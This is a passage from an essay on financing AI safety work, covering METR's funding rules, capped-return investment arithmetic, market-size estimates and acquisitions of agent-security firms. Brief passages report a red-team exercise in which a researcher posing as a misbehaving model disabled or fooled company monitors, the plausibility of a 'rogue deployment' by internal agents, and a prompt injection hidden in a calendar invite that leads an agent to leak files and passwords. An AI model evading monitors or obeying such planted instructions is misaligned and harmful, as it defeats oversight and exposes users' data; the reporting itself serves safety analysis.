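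METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its *Why donate?* adds that METR can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. This rule is stricter than an earlier one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

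METR does accept free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This access can be worth a lot. In March 2026, an attacker stole one of METR's access keys and, over three weeks, used up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had granted for free. METR (2026) says it was slow to notice partly because its own experiments use so much and partly because it had no bill to check. The stolen credits were worth about 7% of its 2024 spending. METR's rule prevents it from taking the companies' money, but if they withdrew their credits, donors would have to cover what might be a large bill.

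Apollo Research takes the opposite view and argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. Charging lets an evaluator expand as demand grows, without having to persuade donors each time it wants to do so. But an evaluator that doesn't charge has no risk of losing a sale over a harsh report.

### What donors have bought

METR's best-known result is that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. METR also ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. AI developers would have had little reason to pay for that trial, since its main finding was bad for sales.

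METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* would have been even harder to sell. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and played the role of a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes.

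The four companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove private information, and any of them could have left partway through without the public knowing. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment, and one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR didn't push back on many redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't fully defend and that mattered little to the conclusions.

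The same weakness appeared when OpenAI asked two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to examine the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered roughly one week and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers had a few days in OpenAI's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. Refusing payment can't fix METR's lack of access.

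Barnes wrote that fundraising constrains METR's hiring to some degree because AI companies' pay keeps rising. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries competitive with what those companies pay. METR must also pay to keep replacing its tests. Most tasks in its original measure of AI agents took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. Longer tasks presumably cost more, because someone has to measure how long they take a person.

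METR said in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The $15 million total is nearly twice what METR spent in 2024. Goodfire's $207 million is 25 times METR's 2024 budget.

### Financing a company without an exit

A founder who wants to sell a safety product usually can't rely on donations and may not have a consultancy to pay for the work. There are several other ways to fund a company that doesn't aim for a very large exit.

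| Structure | Who gets money back, and from what | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-based finance | A lender, from a fixed share of sales | Keep sales coming in from the start |
| Redeemable or capped-return shares | Investors, from sales or profits, up to a set multiple | Grow fast enough to reach the cap |
| Ownership by a purpose trust | Outside lenders or investors, from profits; the trust itself needs no return | Stay profitable without the option of selling the company |
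| Program-related investment | A foundation, from loan payments or a sale of its shares | Show that the money serves a charitable purpose |
| Government contract | Nobody, because the agency is buying work | Meet the agency's specification and survive budget cuts |
| Advance purchase commitment | Nobody, because the buyers pay on delivery | Deliver exactly what the buyers defined, and find cash until then |

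Revenue-based finance is the easiest to arrange for a company that already has customers. The lender provides a sum and takes a few percent of monthly sales until it has received an agreed total. Unlike payments on an ordinary loan, these fall when sales fall. Lighter Capital lends to software startups this way. No AI safety company seems to have announced such a deal, though one that sold monitoring software by subscription could qualify. Conjecture could not have used this kind of finance in early 2022, when it had no sales.

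### $2 million for a capped $6 million

Capped-return shares are closer to venture capital, because the investor takes more risk and expects more for it. Suppose an investor puts $2 million into a safety company in return for 5% of its revenue until the payments total $6 million. The company then buys back the investor's shares for nothing more. Revenue is $5 million in the first year and grows 20% a year, so after n years the investor has received, in millions of dollars,

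0.05 × 5 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2 = 1.25 × (1.2ⁿ − 1).

| Year | Revenue | Payment to the investor | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
| 3 | $7.2 million | $0.36 million | $0.91 million |
| 5 | $10.4 million | $0.52 million | $1.86 million |
| 7 | $14.9 million | $0.75 million | $3.23 million |
| 9 | $21.5 million | $1.07 million | $5.20 million |
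| 10 | $25.8 million | $0.80 million | $6.00 million |

The investor recovers the original $2 million early in the sixth year and reaches the cap during the tenth. Because some of the money arrives early, the return is about 20% a year. If the investor had to wait ten years for the whole $6 million, the return would be less than 12% a year.

That looks good next to the venture funds described earlier, most of which failed to double their investors' money, but it depends on the company succeeding. The $500 million fund in the earlier example spends $400 million on shares and must collect $1.75 billion. If it made only capped investments like this one, it would collect at most $1.2 billion, and only if every company paid in full. If four in ten paid nothing, it would collect $720 million, and its limited partners would get about 1.35 times their money after the firm took its share of the profit.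 The fund could do somewhat better by reinvesting the early payments, but without a Nest or Facebook to make up for its failures, it would have to choose companies that rarely fail.

Even without a cap, the company in the example would return too little for a large fund. Valued at ten times revenue, it would be worth $258 million in the tenth year. A 10% stake would bring in nearly $26 million, which is 13 times the $2 million invested but only about 5% of a $500 million fund. The capped deal is much cheaper for the founders, who pay $6 million in total and still own the company, with no need to sell it.

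This arrangement still puts some pressure on the company. A company that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit would give the investor half of that profit every year. The investor also still wants fast growth, even though its total return is capped, because growth means it is paid sooner. At 40% annual growth the company pays the full $6 million in about seven years, while with no growth it takes 24. Investors may therefore ask for a deadline after which their shares convert into ordinary equity. A founder who is behind schedule could then feel much the same pressure to seek a larger market as one with venture investors.

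### Indie.vc and OpenAI's profit cap

Indie.vc tried to build a fund around a similar arrangement. Bryce Roberts started it in 2015 to back companies that wanted to live on their revenue. Its later contracts let founders buy back most of its stake with a share of their sales, up to three times the investment, and it kept an interest in any company that was sold or raised venture money. In March 2021 Roberts announced that it was winding down because institutional limited partners had not shared founders' enthusiasm for it. This suggests that it was harder to find investors for such a fund than companies willing to take its money. Limited partners had a reasonable motive for staying out, since the arithmetic above shows that an ordinary fund offers a chance at a much higher return.

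OpenAI had the most famous cap on investor returns in AI. In 2019 the nonprofit created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Even the big winners in Horsley Bridge's best funds averaged less than that, so such a cap would never matter for most startups. It could matter for OpenAI only if the company became one of the most valuable in the world, which its founders were planning for.

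OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Investors had pushed for this. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 reportedly could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% in place of its claim on everything above the cap. It now gains from any increase in OpenAI's value, so it probably does better than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if OpenAI is enormously successful.

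The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions in OpenAI's restructuring, according to the *Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring. The group considers the most important concession to be a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

A cap on investors' returns can last only as long as the company doesn't need new money from people who object to it. OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars for computing, so its investors could bargain over terms it had set years before. A company that raises $2 million once and then funds itself from sales is in a much stronger position. Its cap is also easier to keep because the sum at stake is small: a cap of three times the investment limits investors to $6 million.

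### Trusts, foundations and promised customers

A purpose trust holds a company's shares to serve a stated aim, so no owner can sell the company for personal gain. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all of its voting shares into such a trust and gave the rest to a nonprofit, which receives the profits that the company doesn't reinvest. Patagonia could do this because it was already profitable. A trust doesn't provide funding, so a young company would still have to borrow or sell nonvoting shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest example in AI safety, but it only chooses directors. Anthropic's investors own their shares in the ordinary way, with no cap on their returns.

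US foundations can lend to companies or buy their shares through program-related investments. The main purpose must be charitable, and the investment counts toward the roughly 5% of assets that a private foundation must spend each year. When the company repays the money, the foundation has to use it for charitable purposes again. In 2015 the Gates Foundation bought $52 million of shares in the vaccine company CureVac, which agreed in return to make some products available at affordable prices in poor countries.

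Such a deal can be far cheaper for a founder than capped shares. Repaying a $2 million loan at 2% simple interest after ten years costs $2.4 million, compared with $6 million for the capped shares. But the foundation will want evidence of charitable benefit, which is hard to provide for a monitor that may never encounter a scheming model. Hobbhahn's idea of grants that can become investments would use similar funding. No program-related investment in an AI safety startup seems to be well documented, even though several foundations already make grants in the field.

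METR already earns a small part of its income from a government contract with the European AI Office, which it advises on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Three US government marketplaces have rated AE Studio's work, including a version of gradient routing, "Awardable," which makes it easier for an agency to buy the work but doesn't mean that any has. A buyer will want the tool to fit its own needs, and a military customer might care much more about reliability in the field than about whether a model is deceiving its developers.

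In an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet and other companies pledged $925 million through a fund called Frontier to buy carbon removal, a service with few natural customers. The approach addresses weak demand, which hurt clean energy startups and is also a problem for safety evaluations. If foundations or AI companies promised to buy 20 assessments a year at $1 million each for five years, they would commit $100 million. That would provide enough work for the 40 researchers in the earlier testing example. Nobody has yet made such a promise.

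Tech Policy Press published a related proposal for frontier AI companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would bring in the first members. A common fund would make it harder for one developer to punish an assessor for a bad report. But if contributions were voluntary, developers as a group could still reduce them, so assessors would have to avoid offending the whole industry.

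### Scarce money, with its own direction

This kind of funding is small compared with what AI companies spend. In the first quarter of 2026, five companies together raised more than 23,000 times what METR spent in 2024. The $2 million in the capped example would pay for fewer than seven researchers for a year. The funding can also be slow to arrive, because a consultancy's researchers have to wait for its profits and a foundation may take months to approve an unfamiliar kind of investment. In the meantime, a founder who wants to monitor agents might lose the market to Raindrop, which has $35 million.

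Some work, though, needs only a small budget. METR had a smaller budget than many Series A startups, but it got four of the largest AI developers to give it access to their internal models. The comparison with developers' spending matters much more for projects that need a lot of computing, such as automated safety research.

Philanthropy can also provide more money than its critics suggest. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. The grant was larger than METR's whole income in 2024. The Tech Policy Press article calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. The first criticism still applies, because an organization that depends this much on one donor has to worry about what happens when the grant ends.

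Donors also influence what gets done. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists some of Coefficient Giving's grants as general support and others as funding for a particular project, such as a tracker of data centers or a mathematics benchmark. Epoch may have proposed these projects itself, but it would naturally propose what it thought the donor would fund, just as founders adjust a pitch for investors. Unlike an investor, a donor gains nothing if Epoch's market grows. Depending on their interests, donors can pull an organization away from work on extreme risks or toward it, which is probably the work a safety founder would want to do anyway.

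## Which safety products could earn enough for a venture fund

Companies that take venture money, unlike METR and AE Studio, need a product with a large market. A $500 million fund needs a $5 billion exit, which requires $500 million in yearly sales if the company is valued at ten times revenue. Security software for AI agents is the only safety product whose market is already large enough to make that plausible. General model evaluation may also reach that level of sales, but most of what its customers buy has little to do with safety.

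### Six developers at $20 million each

If six leading AI developers each spent $20 million a year on outside safety work, the whole market would be only $120 million a year. The $20 million figure is generous. It is ten times the $2 million per developer in the Apollo example, and would pay for 40 outside assessors at each company at $500,000 per assessor.

A supplier that won the entire $120 million market would have less than a quarter of the $500 million in sales it needs. To reach $500 million with six customers, it would have to charge each of them about $83 million. A supplier with half the market would have $60 million in sales. It would be worth $600 million at ten times revenue, or $300 million at the five times revenue that buyers might pay for expert services. At the $600 million valuation, a 10% stake would return 60% of a $100 million fund but only 2% of a $3 billion fund.

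The $120 million market may not grow as fast as overall spending on AI security, which is rising largely because more businesses are using AI. The number of leading developers is unlikely to grow that way. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast in August that spending on securing AI will rise 68.7% in 2027. If the $120 million market grew at that rate every year, it would pass $500 million within three years, and a supplier with half of it would reach $500 million in sales in about four. For that supplier to reach $500 million with only the current six developers as customers, each would have to spend about $167 million a year on outside safety work. They could probably afford it, but for the same amount each could employ more than 550 researchers of its own at $300,000 a year.

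### Estimates from $275 million to $276 billion

Founders can easily find larger market forecasts for their pitches. The AI Assurance Technology report, published for investors by the venture firm Juniper Ventures in 2024, predicted that the market would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) used that forecast to urge the UK government to support the industry.

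Their list of assurance technologies is very broad. Besides alignment research, model evaluations and interpretability, it includes tamper-proof cases for computer chips, watermarks, content moderation and software that tracks the temperature of hardware in data centers. Some of these products barely exist yet. The forecast also requires the market to more than double every year for seven years. With steady growth, the market would be about $14.5 billion in 2026, five times what Gartner expects customers to spend on securing AI.

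Juniper was one of Apollo's seed investors. It invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, which has put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund. A high forecast helps Juniper and its startups raise money. Juniper's forecast may still be right, but founders who quote it to investors are relying on another investor's estimate.

The UK government wants to build a national AI assurance industry, and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned an economic analysis from the consultancy Frontier Economics. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK and generate £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is roughly their sales minus what they buy from other firms.

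Only 84 of the 524 firms specialize in assurance. They generate £0.36 billion, an average of about £4.3 million each. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 firms with other main businesses and 33 companies that check the AI they use themselves. Most of this market therefore consists of a startup's potential customers and competitors. Much of the work is also far from frontier safety. In a related survey of UK business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% were familiar with red-teaming.

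In 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology projected that the UK AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate of about 18% a year. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) projected more than £18.8 billion for 2035, starting from the same market size. The higher figure depends on barriers to the use of AI falling, and it requires growth of about 30% a year. According to the roadmap, independent assurance firms are also a relatively small part of the market.

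Gartner sells research to technology buyers and suppliers, so it has less at stake in assurance than Juniper does, but its own figures differ widely. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast that customers would spend $492 million on AI governance in 2026 and over $1 billion in 2030. Gartner's August forecast is only $275 million for AI governance platforms in 2026, but with 68% growth the next year, compared with the roughly 19% a year implied by the February figures. Gartner doesn't explain the difference in either release. In January, Gartner (2026) estimated spending on "AI cybersecurity" at $51.3 billion, 18 times its August figure for securing AI. The larger category presumably includes ordinary security products that use AI, as well as products that protect it.

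| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, August 2026 | AI governance platforms | $275 million in 2026 |
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance | $492 million in 2026 |
| DSIT, 2024 | 84 specialized UK firms | £0.36 billion of value added |
| DSIT, 2024 | All 524 UK suppliers | £1.01 billion of value added |
| Gartner, August 2026 | Securing AI | $2.8 billion in 2026 |
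| Gartner, January 2026 | "AI cybersecurity" | $51.3 billion in 2026 |
| Juniper Ventures, 2024 | Assurance technology of every kind | $276 billion in 2030 |

The largest estimate is a thousand times the smallest. Different years and growth rates explain some of the gap, but most of it comes from what each author counts as safety. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a post from the research organization Apart, has the same problem. It contrasts $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the $67 billion must include a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and someone replying on Apart's side agreed.

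None of these estimates gives a separate figure for products that deal with misaligned models, the market many safety founders have in mind. Even the broader categories are a small part of AI spending. Gartner's $2.8 billion is about 0.1% of the $2.5 trillion it expects the world to spend on AI in 2026, far below the mid to high single digits that Eric Ho guessed for risk and compliance before founding Goodfire. More than half of that $2.5 trillion goes to infrastructure such as servers, but even as a share of AI software spending alone, the $2.8 billion is only 0.6%.

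### Comparing the products

The gross margins in this table are the usual ranges for software and consulting. Few of these companies publish their own.

| Product | Likely buyers | Number of buyers | Current yearly spending | Gross margin | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability platforms | AI developers, scientific labs, companies that train models | Probably dozens | No reliable figure | 40–80%, depending on how much researchers' time each customer needs | The largest developers have their own teams |
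| Monitoring and security for agents | Any business that uses AI agents | Many thousands | About $0.9 billion on AI application security and usage control | 70–80% | Large security companies bundle similar tools |
| General evaluation software | AI developers, businesses that build AI products | Thousands | Over $100 million at Arena alone | 70–80% | Free tests and rankings |
| Expert testing | Leading AI developers, governments | About a dozen developers | Probably tens of millions of dollars | 30–40% | Customers control access and can do the work themselves |
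| Compliance software | Large companies, especially in regulated industries | Thousands | $275 million to $492 million | 70–80% | Demand depends on new laws |
| Certification and insurance | AI startups that sell to large businesses | Thousands | No reliable figure | 30–40% on audits, plus commission on policies | Insurers have few past claims to set prices from |

Security for agents attracts the most money. In the August forecast, the whole market for securing AI reaches almost $7.7 billion in 2028, so a company would need 6.5% of it to have $500 million in sales. This would be much harder for a company that stayed in one category. In AI application security, for example, it would need 59% of the $851 million that Gartner forecasts for 2027.

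One of these companies, Zenity, keeps an inventory of a business's AI agents, records what each can reach, and blocks actions that break the customer's rules. The software company F5, which had already bought CalypsoAI, agreed in December 2026 to buy Zenity for about $700 million. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) describes the kind of attack that both companies want to stop. An attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation, an agent reads it, and the agent then exposes files and passwords, even though it had permission for every step it took. To catch this, software has to compare what the agent is doing with what it is supposed to do. The same comparison could expose a misaligned agent that strays from its task, but not one that pursues another goal while appearing to do its job.

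F5 is paying $700 million for Zenity, a high price relative to Zenity's sales. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that F5 expects Zenity to contribute $20 million of revenue in the current fiscal year. F5 will own Zenity for roughly six to nine months of that year, so Zenity's yearly revenue is probably between $27 million and $40 million. The price is about 17 to 26 times that. If other buyers paid the same multiple, a company would need only $190 million to $285 million in yearly sales to sell for $5 billion. But buyers tend to pay such multiples for small, fast-growing companies, and a company with ten times Zenity's sales would probably sell for a lower multiple.

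No company selling agent security has sold for close to $5 billion. In June the identity-security company SailPoint bought Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). The largest deal by July was Cyera's purchase of Oasis Security for about $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents*). A 10% stake in Oasis would return only a fifth of a $500 million fund. Security companies can grow much larger. CrowdStrike agreed in November to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion, but Zscaler sells general network security, so a founder hoping to match that price would have to sell far more than protection for AI agents.

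The margin in the table also depends on how thoroughly a monitor reads the agents' work. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year running agents and pays a vendor $100,000 to monitor them. If the vendor rereads everything with a model that costs a tenth as much to run as the agents, it spends the whole $100,000 and has no gross margin. With a model that costs a hundredth as much, it spends $10,000 and has a 90% margin. Investors will prefer the cheaper monitor, and so will most customers if it is also faster, but catching a model that is hiding something may require the expensive one.

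Compliance software could support a good small company, but in August Gartner forecast $462 million for the entire category in 2027, less than the $500 million one company would need. The software may also do little for safety. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

Certification and insurance have more potential buyers than expert testing does. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells an audit and an insurance policy together to AI startups, which use them to reassure large customers, according to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. An insurer backs the policy, so AIUC probably keeps only a commission on it. If a startup paid $50,000 each for the audit and the policy, and AIUC kept 15% of the policy's price, AIUC would earn $57,500 per customer and need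 about 8,700 customers to reach $500 million in revenue. Most of that revenue would come from audits, which take experts' time unless software can do much of the testing.

*What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a post by someone deciding whether to start a company, concludes that it is hard to find a market outside cybersecurity and evaluations that is both large enough and important for AI safety. The figures mostly support this, although the large market in evaluation is for comparisons like Arena's rather than tests of whether a model is dangerous.

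### What could enlarge demand

A law that requires testing helps a startup most if it applies to many companies. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways point to Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, reduce risks, document serious incidents and protect the models from attack. If a dozen developers each responded by buying five outside tests a year at $1 million each, they would spend $60 million a year, half the market in the six-developer example. If a law instead led 20,000 businesses to spend $25,000 each on checking the AI they use, the market would be $500 million, but nearly all the checks would be for ordinary problems such as bias or leaked data.

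Gartner forecast in February that AI rules would cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030 and produce $1 billion of compliance spending in total, which suggests that even widespread regulation might not create a huge market. Britain has so far preferred to encourage demand. In its 2025 roadmap, the government judged the market too immature for it to certify assurance methods or accredit firms, and instead offered an £11 million innovation fund and work toward a voluntary code of ethics.

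Insurers and large customers could require tests without waiting for a law. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) explains that AIUC ties the price and availability of its insurance to audit results. AIUC's standard also requires certified companies to have third parties test for hallucinations at least quarterly. If 5,000 startups bought four such tests a year at $10,000 each, they would spend $200 million, more than the six developers would spend in the earlier example. These tests are a promising source of steady sales, although they too would mostly cover everyday failures.

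A lower premium alone won't pay for much testing. If a good result cuts a $50,000 premium by 20%, the test saves the customer $10,000. The customer will pay more than that only if the result also helps it win contracts, so the demands of large buyers probably matter more than those of insurers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, expects that businesses buying AI models may demand independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AIUC helps fund the institute he founded to promote such audits, so his prediction partly reflects the hopes of people who would benefit if it came true.

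Incidents can also create demand quickly, as OpenAI's interest in Goodfire after its security breaches suggests. DSIT found that most buyers of AI assurance want to protect their reputation, which suggests that publicity influences them more than a technical finding would. But demand that follows an incident may fade, and it tends to help products that would have stopped that failure more than tests for dangers nobody has seen yet.

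A rise in attacks on AI systems mainly helps security companies. Gartner attributes part of its 2026 forecast to growing vulnerabilities and to attacks through the outside software that AI projects depend on. It expects that by 2029, over half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls or use hidden instructions. A business that fears these attacks has good reason to buy a product like Zenity's, but no particular reason to pay for research on whether a model might develop goals of its own.

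### What could shrink it

Large security companies are already adding these products to what they sell. In November 2026 CrowdStrike announced it would buy Fiddler, which tests and monitors AI agents, and Dreadnode, which attacks them to find weaknesses. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that about four fifths of that sum is believed to be for Fiddler. CrowdStrike will build Dreadnode's technology into its existing product for securing agents, which is also getting a switch to shut down misbehaving agents. Fortinet has made a similar purchase (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*).

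Suppose a startup charges $100,000 a year for a monitor, and the customer's main security supplier adds a similar one to its existing contract for free. The startup has to persuade the customer that its monitor is worth $100,000 more than the free one. The startup's monitor may well catch more failures, but as with Watcher, the customer may not notice if the extra failures are rare. Gartner expects established suppliers to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways (software that controls the traffic between a business and its AI models). Startups are more common in application security and usage control, and Gartner expects large security companies to buy many of them.

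Bundling therefore makes a sale for a few hundred million dollars more likely and a $5 billion company less likely. Such a sale could suit a small fund well. A large fund would want its startup to refuse early offers and add products until it can compete with CrowdStrike. Adding those products would move the startup further from any special interest in safety.

AI developers can also do much of this work themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have built monitors for their own agents, and they can include such tools with the models they sell. OpenAI's planned cybersecurity business may compete with startups for ordinary customers. Such competition would hurt sellers of monitoring software more than outside testers, whose value lies in their independence.

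Free products limit what startups can charge. Two of the examples in Apart's post listing commercial opportunities, IBM's toolkit for reducing discrimination and the monitoring software Prometheus, are free and open source. Two others, Fiddler and Lakera, have since agreed to sell themselves to security companies. A free tool can also win users for a paid one, as Apollo hopes to do with Watcher. But when a nonprofit releases a good safety test for free, startups have one less thing to sell, which may be better for safety.

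### A sale to an AI developer

As the talks between OpenAI and Goodfire suggest, an AI developer may pay for how useful a safety company is to it, whatever the company's sales. Suppose a safety problem is delaying the release of a model that would add $12 billion a year to a developer's revenue. The developer loses $1 billion in revenue for each month of delay, so a tool that ended the delay five months sooner would be worth $5 billion to it, before costs.

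An AI developer won't pay billions of dollars for a safety startup if it can get the same help for less. If 50 researchers could rebuild the startup's tool quickly and would each accept $10 million to join the developer, hiring them would cost $500 million. To sell for billions, the startup needs something the developer can't soon reproduce, such as methods that few other people understand or data that took years to collect.

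AI developers take part in this market. Anthropic and Cohere were among the companies that announced significant security deals in October 2026, a month in which *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) reports 37 deals in all. Such deals don't establish that developers will pay billions for safety research. If each of six developers had a 2% chance of making a $5 billion offer, and the chances were independent, a company would have about an 11% chance of receiving at least one, which is higher than the 5% chance of a $5 billion exit in the broad plan described earlier. But nobody knows the real chances, and they aren't independent, since a fall in AI investment would make all six developers less willing to spend.

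Founders whose investors accept this bet have less reason to move into general AI tools and a strong reason to work on the problems currently delaying or embarrassing the largest developers.
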